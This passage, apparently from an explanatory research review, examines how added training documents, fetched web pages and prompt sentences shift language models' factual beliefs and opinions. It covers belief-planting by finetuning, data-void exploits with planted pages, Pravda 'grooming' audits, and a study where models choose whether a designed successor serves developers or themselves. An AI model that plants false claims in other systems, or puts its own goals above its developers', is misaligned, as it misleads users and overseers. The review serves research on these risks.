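Some of the pattern could be regression to the mean. Suppose that no belief changes at all, but that every score contains a random part that differs between the two measurements. Statements with unusually high first scores will then tend to score lower the second time. If *R* is the stable share of the variation in scores, and the random parts are independent and equally large, the correlation between the first score and the change is

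−√((1 − *R*)/2)

A correlation of −0.39 would require an *R* of about 0.70, which is believable for a small probe. A correlation of −0.67 would require an *R* of about 0.10, so nearly all the variation in scores would have to be noise. The unrelated statements also showed no systematic trend, though random error should have produced one if their first scores were as widely spread. Regression to the mean may well explain the result on negations, but probably not all of the result on consequences.

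Training also pulled extreme scores towards the middle of the scale, whatever the statements were about. In the larger model, the gap between the average scores of plain truths and plain falsehoods shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematical reasoning, which involved no false claims, reduced the gap to 0.75, so a smaller gap is not a sure sign that false documents have weakened particular beliefs.

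A further problem is that the distance a score moves differs from where it ends. The scores for the implanted claims themselves show this.

| Claim | Model | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong baking instructions | 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.80 |
| Wrong baking instructions | 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | 0.47 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.89 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | 0.94 |
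| New dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | 0.99 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | 0.94 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the claim about baking rose four times as much as the claim about the planet, but it was the only claim to finish below one half. The planet claim started with almost no room to rise. The earlier arithmetic also predicts a large rise for an improbable claim, even though such a claim needs more text in total.

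### Which explanation fits which result?

No single explanation covers all these findings.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The new training leaves out the old documents | Small models adopt Marseille; preferences follow the mix of true and false statements | The weak effect on the guessing game |
| Extreme scores have more room to move | Much of the probe result | Actual reversals, such as Paris to Marseille |
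| A popular answer can belong to a weakly held claim | More flips among neighbouring facts with popular answers | Any result about the targeted fact |
| Repeating a claim takes less change than using it | The gap between direct preference and choice of card | The bushfire story, which spread without its number |

The absence of the old documents best reconciles these experiments with the rule, since it applies to the two sets of experiments in which models clearly adopted false answers to well-known questions. It also means that whoever controls the last stage of a model's training can overturn a well-known fact with a modest amount of text. The rule can at most protect such facts from people who add pages to a much larger collection.

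Churina and colleagues provide some further support for the idea that a model needs to change less to repeat a claim than to use it. They trained their models on English passages and then asked some of the questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers than before in both languages, but in Russian they were more likely to give an unclear answer than the false one. The researchers also estimated which answer a model favoured at each layer. In one falsely trained model, the correct answer, the cheetah, was favoured over the false one, the tiger, until around the 26th of 36 layers. It looks as if training left the old belief in place and changed only the final answer, but this pattern did not hold for other questions. For one about the zebra, the model favoured the false answer from as early as the 9th layer.

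A single experiment could test these explanations together, because they make different predictions. Researchers would choose ordinary false claims about famous and obscure subjects, and use a model with public training data so that they could count the documents for and against each claim. They would train one set of copies of the model on the new documents alone, and another on the new documents mixed with the old ones at their natural frequency. If one true answer has a thousand times as much support as another, then by the earlier arithmetic, matching the better-supported answer should take about three times as many new documents in the first set and about a thousand times as many in the second.

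To separate popularity from entrenchment, some of the obscure claims should have famous answers, such as a false country for a little-known company. The experiment should also test every claim with a direct question, a decision that depends on it and a request for a longer piece of writing. If the famous claims took no more new documents to plant than the obscure ones, even with the old documents present, the rule would be wrong for ordinary training as well.

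## Does the same difference appear when the model reads the claim while answering?

A chatbot with web search can pick up a false claim from a page it has just fetched, with no change to its weights. When the page contradicts what the model learned in training, researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from conflicts among the supplied texts and from conflicts within a model's memory, where different wordings of a question produce different answers.

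The difference between the clock and the capital also appears in this setting, but the model's memory protects a well-known fact less than we might expect. Most current models repeat a single false sentence if nothing else they read contradicts it, even when the subject is famous. A question about the French capital is probably safer mainly because a web search will return many pages that answer it correctly.

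### Does fame protect a remembered answer?

The same difference appeared in early experiments. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, which produced nearly 63,000 prompts. They tested models from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

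Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often it mentions each country. The models kept the true capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. Larger models kept it more often overall, and the increase appeared first for the best-known countries.

The models also accepted Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, as Poland's capital more readily than Beijing. This may be because a model that has firmly learned that Beijing is China's capital is less likely to accept it as Poland's.

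Yu and colleagues also changed the outcome by adjusting a single attention head, one of the many components that move information between tokens. When they reversed the effect of one head that favoured remembered capitals, a Pythia model gave the false city 88 per cent of the time. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work in which such heads changed roles when the conflict between memory and text was slightly altered, so a single head is unlikely to control which of the two a model uses in general.

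Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that apply to any question. The persuasion score measures how far a text *c* moves the answers to a question *q* about some person, place or thing:

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*)]

Here p(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of answer *a* after the model reads the text, and p(*a* | *q*) is the average of this probability over all the texts in the comparison. Suppose Paris averages 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, and one text brings both to 0.5. Its score is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 in natural logarithms. A text that leaves the probabilities at their averages scores zero. The score doesn't distinguish shifts toward the correct answer from shifts away from it, so a true sentence that makes the model more certain of Paris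 also counts as persuasive.

The susceptibility score measures how movable the answer is, by averaging the persuasion score over texts:

χ(*q*) = Σ_c p(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*)

The score is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer when the model reads a text. It is zero if the model gives the same answer whatever it reads.

Du and colleagues tested 122 kinds of question, such as what a place's official language is. For each kind they used 50 real names, such as Adele, and 50 invented ones, such as Udo König. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The gap generally grew with model size, and there was no significant difference in the smallest model.

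So obscurity made answers easier to change, but not for every kind of question. Susceptibility was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the number of times a name appeared near its answer in the training text. Names that appeared rarely had both high and low susceptibility scores, while very common ones tended to have low scores.

The design also limits how well these scores measure the effect of false claims. The researchers wrote 600 short texts for each kind of question, and only six of them mention any given name, so the susceptibility score for Adele includes many texts about other people. Texts that mentioned the name moved answers more than those that didn't, so those six have a disproportionate effect on the score. But part of the difference may arise because answers about an invented person change with whatever text comes before the question.

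### What do current models do with one false sentence?

Newer models follow the text much more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five of them on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It divided the questions into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model read a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, under three conditions.

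In the first, the sentence came directly before the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question from memory, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used only 100 questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the text might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence for the least and most viewed subjects.

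| Model | Sentence alone: obscure / famous | After the model's own answer: obscure / famous | Told to use its own knowledge: obscure / famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 12% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 12% / 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% / 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 76% / 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 56% / 27% |

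When the models had only the sentence to go on, the subject's fame made almost no difference, except for Llama. Some of Llama's resistance arose because the sentences gave absurd false answers, such as one that named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. When the models had first answered from memory, four of the five followed the sentence about 20 to 30 percentage points less often for famous subjects than for obscure ones. Gemini still followed it almost every time.

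Telling the models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect. The gaps between obscure and famous subjects are less certain here because each group contained only 33 or 34 questions. For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the difference is four questions in one group versus one or none in the other.

These figures show that text in the prompt overrides a model's memory much more easily than new training documents do. A model that has already named the right director of a famous film may still change its answer after reading one sentence with a false name. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a claim by training, although those claims lasted beyond a single conversation and survived some challenges. Jeripity Venkata's scoring checks only whether the answer contains the false name, so a reply that attributes the name to the new source also counts as following that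 source.

The protection for famous subjects could also come from the model having learned the correct answer firmly, with page views serving as a rough sign of that. With no text supplied, the five models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of their original answers from memory must have been guesses, and guesses were probably more common on obscure subjects. In a related test, Llama followed a false sentence 83 per cent of the time when its original answer had been wrong and 57 per cent when it had been right. The main analysis did not control for whether the original answer was right.

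*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes or attracts dispute predicts a model's resistance to a supplied text better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as the measure. But editors may revise a film's entry many times without changing its director, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

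The quality of the false text also matters. Jeripity Venkata compares two older studies that seemed to contradict each other. In one, researchers swapped a single name in an existing passage, and models kept their remembered answer about 47 per cent of the time. In the other, models read fluent passages supporting the false answer and followed them about 96 per cent of the time. After a swap, the rest of the passage still describes the original person, which may reveal that the name is false.

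### Is a model that follows a text able to use it?

The difference between new and contradictory claims is larger when the model has to reason from what it reads. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 premises and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether heavy rain improves his health. A model's training data is unlikely to mention Timmy's diet. Another premise, that heavy rain makes deserts expand, contradicts what the model has learned. The question was whether rain helps cactuses grow.

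When the premise repeated something the models had learned, they were right at least 90 per cent of the time. When it added new information, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 per cent. When it contradicted earlier knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper notes that the models may partly resist even the new premises, because rain doesn't normally make children eat vegetables. By that account, accuracy falls in both cases because the premise conflicts with what the models have learned, and it falls less for the premise about Timmy because the conflict is smaller.

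Some of the wrong answers may be reasonable, because a model that reads an odd premise about deserts could take the next question to be about the real world. The researchers also suspect that developers' later training, which rewards factual accuracy, discourages models from going along with false premises.

Sutradhar and Roger's attempt to make models believe facts in the prompt shows a disadvantage of a claim having no rival. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a labelled field containing its fact. They then put facts the model had never seen in the same field. On simple questions, the model used the new fact without citing the prompt in 86 per cent of cases after training on 10,000 facts, up from 9 per cent before training.

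The researchers sorted the facts by the strength of the model's prior, much as Slocum and colleagues did. When the model had to estimate a quantity or work out a consequence, it used new facts from most groups nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that one fact did. The exception was events after the end of its training data. The researchers think the model attributed these events to the prompt because it had no knowledge of them. Absurd claims and claims about these later events also held up worst when the model was challenged.

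This suggests that a model may readily repeat a web page's claim about the baker but name the page as its source. Readers can then judge the page for themselves, which makes it harder to pass off the claim as common knowledge. The comparison with a village clock is loose, though, because some of the later events in this study were spectacular, such as the discovery of a new fundamental force or the disappearance of Jupiter's Great Red Spot. No document directly contradicts such claims, but they fit badly with physics or with several centuries of observation.

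### What if the supplied texts disagree with each other?

Web searches usually return several pages, and if those pages disagree about an obscure subject, the model's memory can't settle the disagreement. Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested this situation in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*. They invented bands, newspapers, companies and other organisations, and inserted two conflicting sentences about each into a collection of real news articles. In one article, for example, the original singer of the band Cinderfax was John Delcroft, and in another he was John Ashwren. They then asked twelve models to name the singer.

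The models almost never mentioned both names. With about 1,000 words of news, no model gave both names more than 23 times in 2,400 questions, and GPT-5.2 never did. With about 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both 13 times. The researchers had asked for "only the full name", which discourages a longer answer, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction in a smaller test.

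The models' choice between the names depended partly on language. When the two sentences were in different languages, most models tended to avoid the one in Russian, and several preferred the one in Chinese. The models also tended to prefer the sentence in the language of the question. Earlier work by the same researchers found that models relied more on a claim that appeared several times. Östling and Kurfalı also cite research from 2026 in which repetition led models to prefer a claim from an unreliable source over one from a credible source.

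So extra copies of a claim can help it during answering as well as training, but during answering, only the copies that the search engine passes to the model count. Three hundred pages about the baker have no more effect than three if the model receives only three.

### Can a single page answer for an invented subject?

Golebiewski and boyd first described data voids (questions with few credible documents) in search engines. They give the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before, and false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before official information did, so people who searched for the town's name found those claims. A chatbot can make the problem worse because it may turn a few dubious pages into one fluent answer and leave out the signs that would have made a reader suspicious.

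In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids. They invented harmless false claims, checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them, and published one web page for each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and supported this with an invented study of how well red shows up in humid haze. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term the researchers had made up.

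After about ten days, the researchers began asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim, in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They repeated the questions daily and analysed the 504 answers from the 25th day. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of them, nearly always as a cited source. Where the page was published made the largest difference. The table pools the results for the three chatbots.

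| Where the page was | Answers | Answers in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A site more than six years old | 180 | 56% |
| A new site that the researchers submitted to Google | 189 | 29% |
| A new site left for search engines to discover | 135 | 0% |

These invented claims reached the answers through retrieval. The pages were less than a month old, the researchers had checked what ChatGPT could find before they published them, and most of the affected answers linked to the page. In five answers, a chatbot used the invented details without a link. Someone who saw only one of those answers could easily conclude that the model had learned the claim in training.

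When a page's content appears in an answer, that doesn't necessarily mean the model believed it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a page's content, 40 included a warning or some expression of doubt. The other 109, or 22 per cent of all 504 answers, passed on the content without one. Sceptical questions made warnings more common, but even then only 29 per cent of Gemini's affected answers had one, compared with 54 per cent of ChatGPT's.

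In this experiment, Guerra and colleagues also assume that users have already heard the strange claim and use its key words in their questions. A person who asked what had happened at the airshow might never come across the page about red aircraft. Similarly, one page about the baker can reach only people who ask about that village's clock.

How well the claim fitted other knowledge may also have mattered. Pages tied to recent events did best, while conspiracy claims, such as one that governments were using 5G towers to move people to the countryside, did worst. The researchers suggest that questions about conspiracies may trigger the chatbots' safeguards. Alternatively, the models, or the search systems behind them, may give less weight to a claim that fits badly with the information they already have.

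The experiment can't show that the same page would fail on a well-known subject, because all 56 cases were data voids. Guerra and colleagues leave that comparison to future work and note that a fair test would have to keep the topic as constant as possible. In one informal probe, they tied a nonsensical claim about an acrylic-nails company to the heavily covered Epstein files, and the planted page appeared in one of nine answers.

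### Why do two audits of Russian propaganda disagree?

Outside the laboratory, the main dispute about data voids concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Gizmodo reports that it produced more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls publishing such material in the hope that chatbots will reproduce it "LLM grooming".

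In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33 per cent of the time. The audit tested 15 claims, according to a copy of NewsGuard's text in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 per cent of answers and gave no real response in 18 per cent.

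Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a few weeks later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed.

Five of their questions covered claims from the NewsGuard audit, such as whether the Ukrainian president had banned the social network Truth Social. Another five were about narrow details in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three were about broad claims that major news outlets have often debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

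| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from the NewsGuard audit | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

We would expect this pattern if obscurity matters. On well-covered questions, a search finds plenty of better sources, and the Pravda pages never appear among the citations. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the references to Pravda better than successful grooming does.

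The choice of subjects explains only part of the gap between the audits. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would be 13 per cent, far below 33 per cent.

The wording of the questions may account for more. Alyukov and colleagues asked plainly whether something had happened and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain its answer and list its sources. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. A prompt that takes the false claim for granted, or asks for an article about it, is less likely to make the model check the claim. NewsGuard also tested at least six chatbots that the later study left out.

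The timing could matter too. By April 2025, NewsGuard's report and the press coverage of it had put new debunkings online, so some of the claims in the audit may no longer have been data voids when the second group of researchers asked about them.

Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and that it counted claims as repeated even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard lists debunked claims separately, which partly answers the second objection. But a chatbot can repeat a claim and express doubt about it without rejecting it, and outsiders can't check how NewsGuard counted such answers without seeing the rules.

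The data-void explanation fits the citations much better than the false answers. Only 4 of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim, and the other 17 false answers cited no Pravda site. About two thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, which never cited the network. Gemini may have used pages without linking to them, as it did in a few of the answers that Guerra and colleagues collected. It may also have learned the claims in training or guessed "yes". Alyukov and colleagues consider invented answers unlikely, partly because several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions. But the chatbots would also agree if they shared a tendency to say yes to plausible questions.

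Pravda citations cluster on narrow questions, but that also does little to rule out grooming. By the arithmetic for pretraining, planted documents should have the most effect where few others exist, so grooming through training data would also show up mainly on narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues reason instead that successful grooming would produce references across all kinds of question. A network that publishes millions of articles may fill data voids even if no one targeted them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could target data voids deliberately, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same stories.

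Repeating the questions with web search switched off would help distinguish between the explanations. If a chatbot then stopped supporting a claim, retrieval was probably responsible. If it continued, the claim might be in its weights, since planted pages can enter the training data if they get past a developer's filters. The researchers would also need to ask about equally narrow claims that no one has published, because a chatbot that supported those as often as Pravda's would be guessing.

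## Can added documents shift a contested opinion or a value?

Most of the claims discussed so far have a correct answer that most documents agree on. People who write for future models often care about questions without that agreement, such as whether rent control helps tenants or whether it is wrong to farm animals. Because many documents support each side, a model may give each answer a probability near one half. It might do the same on a question it has read nothing about, but new text affects the two cases very differently.

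### What can 500 documents do against 100,000?

Suppose that 50,000 documents argue that rent control helps tenants, another 50,000 argue that it harms them, and an author adds 500 to the first group. If a developer trains a new model on everything and its answers match the frequencies in the text, the probability of the first answer is

*p* = 50,500/100,500 ≈ 0.5025

or 50.25 per cent. The author has moved it by a quarter of a percentage point. The same 500 documents would settle a question that nobody else had written about. Even against 50,000 documents that all disagree, they would raise a claim from zero to about 1 per cent, which is four times the movement. So a prior near the middle doesn't make an opinion easy to shift. To reach 60 per cent, the author would need 25,000 new documents.

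A developer who finetunes a finished model only on one-sided documents needs far fewer. In the earlier formula with η at 0.1, each document shifts the log-odds by 0.05 when the two views are equally likely, and by slightly less as the model comes to expect the new view. About 9 documents would raise the new view's probability from 50 to 60 per cent.

If the model always gives its most probable answer, 500 documents could break an exact tie, but real questions are rarely that evenly balanced. With 52,000 documents on one side and 48,000 on the other, adding 500 to the smaller side makes no difference that a user would notice.

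The formula also doesn't account for who is writing. A tenants' union and a landlords' magazine take predictable sides on rent control, and a model that predicts both well has learned which view goes with which kind of writer. An average of 50 per cent can therefore come from two confident, opposite predictions. When a user asks a chatbot for its opinion, the answer depends partly on which kind of writer the developer later trained it to resemble.

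A model can therefore describe a view well without endorsing it. Suppose one economist has proposed an unusual form of rent control. A few hundred documents might be enough for a model to explain the proposal and the arguments for it, since no other text describes it differently. But whether the model recommends the proposal also depends on the rest of its training text about rents, which may outweigh the new documents.

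### Do models' opinions follow the balance of their training text?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political balance of several public training collections. In a sample of 473,837 documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data, they classified 18,196 as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. All four pretraining collections leaned left, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The full OLMo 3 pretraining collection is over four terabytes, so 500 added documents would be a very small share of it.

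They then put 239 statements from European voting advice websites to the models trained on these collections. They sampled 2,160 answers to each statement, using many different wordings, and calculated how consistently each model supported or opposed eight broad policies. The models' positions correlated with those in their training documents, with an average *r* of 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets.

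This correlation is weaker evidence of frequency matching for opinions than it appears. It rests on only eight policies, and the positions expressed in the four pretraining collections are so similar (*r* = 0.96 on average) that a model's answers would probably correlate with a collection it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues also stress that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the answers.

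Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, continued pretraining an open model on news that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates, and its answers changed. For comparison, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* also reports results for non-scripted media and ordinary web text. The researchers also audited models in many languages and found that answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The paper describes this audit as correlational, so the pretraining experiment is needed to test whether the training text causes the difference.

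A question that is contested in one language can therefore be nearly one-sided in another. The researchers report on the politics site Good Authority that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia text in a typical Chinese-language training set. A government that controls much of the press can change the balance of documents in a way that an ordinary author cannot.

The Pravda network may also publish enough to matter. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. This supports one step in the case for grooming through training data, but it doesn't show that the pages survive developers' filters or change a model's opinion about the war in Ukraine.

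### Are disputed facts harder to update from a supplied text?

An early test, *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), found that a text in the prompt does not easily change a model's answer when the model has learned several answers to the question. It compared facts that stay the same, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. The disputed facts came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where one editor had replaced a word and another had put it back.

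They put each question to three models with 7 billion parameters, first alone and then with a passage that gave an answer. For the first two kinds of fact, they also used passages in which a false answer replaced the true one. The table shows how often a model switched to the passage's answer.

| Kind of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Changes over time | 61% | 52% | 45% |
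| Disputed | 64% | 63% | 60% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that conflicting versions of a fact in a model's memory make the model harder to update. But the models seldom repeated their original answer when a passage contradicted it. Llama 2 did so in 6 per cent of cases for unchanging facts and 9 per cent for the other two kinds. Most of the extra failures on changing facts were answers that matched neither the original nor the passage, which could simply mean that the passages were harder to read. The models also had few correct answers to overturn, since without a passage they answered at most 13 per cent of the questions about unchanging facts correctly.

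Later results are mixed. One 2026 study, described earlier, found that dispute and change predict resistance better than popularity does, but Jeripity Venkata found no effect from the number of edits. None of these tests is specifically about opinions, because a disputed word in an encyclopedia can be a date or a name.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' political views shifted after they read long material or carried out research, even though the tasks did not ask them to change their minds. Their stated views shifted more, and more consistently, than their behaviour. Conservative reading had a larger effect than progressive reading. The paper attributes this to the models' progressive starting point, which left more room to move in the other direction. Masking the sentences most relevant to the topic made no consistent difference, so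 the general slant of the material may have mattered more than any particular argument.

### Do conversations teach opinions better than documents do?

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested two ways of changing a model's outlook. In the first, the researchers finetuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. This changed the models' answers most on direct political questions and less on questions further from the training topics, but it also changed their results on a separate task that measured gender bias.

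In the second, they used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. These changed the tone of the models' answers to questions directly about those subjects, but did not change answers to loosely related questions or behaviour on other tasks. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on facts does.

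The subjects could explain part of the difference, since the conversations were about politics in general and the documents were about three narrow issues. Another plausible reason is that a conversation in which the assistant expresses an opinion is an example of what the assistant does, while a document about conditions on factory farms leaves open what an assistant should do about them. A false baking temperature affects a recipe or the code for an oven because those tasks need a temperature, but few tasks need an opinion on medical overdiagnosis.

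Training a model on question-and-answer pairs about one subject can shift its views on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat finetuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation checks. The model's views then moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste.

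A version with pseudoscientific answers about food made the model more credulous on many other subjects. On the researchers' scale from scientific to credulous, the effect was 0.88 for health questions, 0.87 for history and archaeology, and 0.58 for financial decisions. The model seems to have learned a general character from the narrow examples, which would explain why the effect was about as large for history and archaeology as for health.

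The direction of such a shift isn't always predictable. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer those from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially from the original model's, but usually to similar positions, with no clear lean either way. A change in political answers after finetuning is therefore weak evidence that the model absorbed the political content of its training data. A study needs a control model trained on the opposite view, as Graham and colleagues had.

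In one experiment, training on documents worked much better than training on conversations at getting a model to show more concern for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 questions about animal welfare, judged by another language model, the copy trained on documents scored 77 per cent and the other scored 40.

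The first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from only 0.19 million. Besides describing animals, the documents followed a template that claimed empathy for other species comes naturally to AI assistants trained to behave well, and that presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions take for granted.

That link to AI seems to have mattered. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated 5,400 documents with the link and 5,400 that didn't mention AI. The model trained on the first set showed noticeably more concern for animals. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the ICML study, whose documents were about farms, gig work and medicine. Documents may change a model's behavior more readily when they describe how a model behaves.

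The scores deserve some caution because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the training documents. When other models wrote the documents from the same template, scores fell from 47 per cent to 37 per cent with Grok and 38 per cent with Claude Haiku. The researchers suggest that Gemini wrote better training data, but the judge might also have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

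### Is a model's own conduct an obscure subject?

Nothing has been written about a model that doesn't exist yet. If the model treated itself as a new subject, a few pages about how it behaves might be enough to shape it, as with the village clock. But developers train their models to answer as an AI assistant, and a great deal has already been written about AI, so a few pages may not be enough.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that reads about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power becomes more likely to act that way. Their pretraining data already covered AI well. A filter for text about AI, and for fiction and other text about hostile non-human minds, flagged 9.3 per cent of the data, and much of the flagged text described AI systems that deceive people or seize power.

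They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model received the ordinary text, and another received it with the flagged text removed. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1 per cent of the total. One of these two received documents that showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other received documents that showed them behaving well.

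The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents, about 2,800 per question, covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, covered scenarios | Bad action chosen, other scenarios |
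|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good conduct had a large effect, which extended to scenarios they didn't cover, while the documents about bad conduct had a much smaller effect. Frequency matching can't explain this difference, because the two sets contained about the same number of tokens. If we count the text already in the corpus as 100 units, with 45 about bad conduct and 55 about good conduct, the added documents about bad conduct acted like 12 extra units and those about good conduct like 400.

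One possible explanation is that good conduct fits better with the rest of what a model has learned. When Tice and colleagues removed the text about AI, the model became less likely to choose the bad action, although a model with no view should have moved towards 50 per cent. Perhaps it fell back on what conscientious people do in similar situations. Documents about well-behaved AI would then agree with a lot of text about people, while documents about scheming AI would conflict with it. Tice and colleagues also point out that their documents about good conduct often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, which the model without text about AI had hardly ever seen.

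So AI conduct is a widely covered subject, though particular situations within it may be obscure. There are many stories about murderous computers but probably few careful accounts of an AI that designs its successor honestly, so an author who writes one may be filling a gap. But the experiment used thousands of documents for each situation and about 7.5 million in all for each of the two models, so it provides little evidence about what a few essays could do.

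The test is also a limited measure of conduct, because the models only chose between two written options in a single turn and were too weak to carry out a deception or seize resources. A model could learn which option a good AI assistant would choose without behaving that way during a long task.

### What does later training leave in place?

Developers often turn a pretrained model into an assistant in two stages of finetuning. Supervised finetuning trains it on example conversations, then preference training uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. Both stages come after training on the documents and use the format of a real conversation. They also train the assistant's answers directly, whereas most documents only show what other writers think. A developer can therefore teach a model to decline to take sides on rent control, however many documents in favour of it the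 model was trained on.

Supervised finetuning strengthened OLMo 3's existing political views instead of replacing them. The finetuning data contained over six times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents, compared with less than twice as many in the pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues found that the finetuning data leaned significantly further to one side than the pretraining collections on five of the eight policies. The model already leaned the same way before finetuning. Anyone who used pretraining documents to push the other way would have to overcome both the balance of the web and the developer's finetuning data.

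Brazilek and Tidmarsh used their documents to teach the model concern for animals, then finetuned it on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. They found that the documents' effect could largely disappear after this finetuning.

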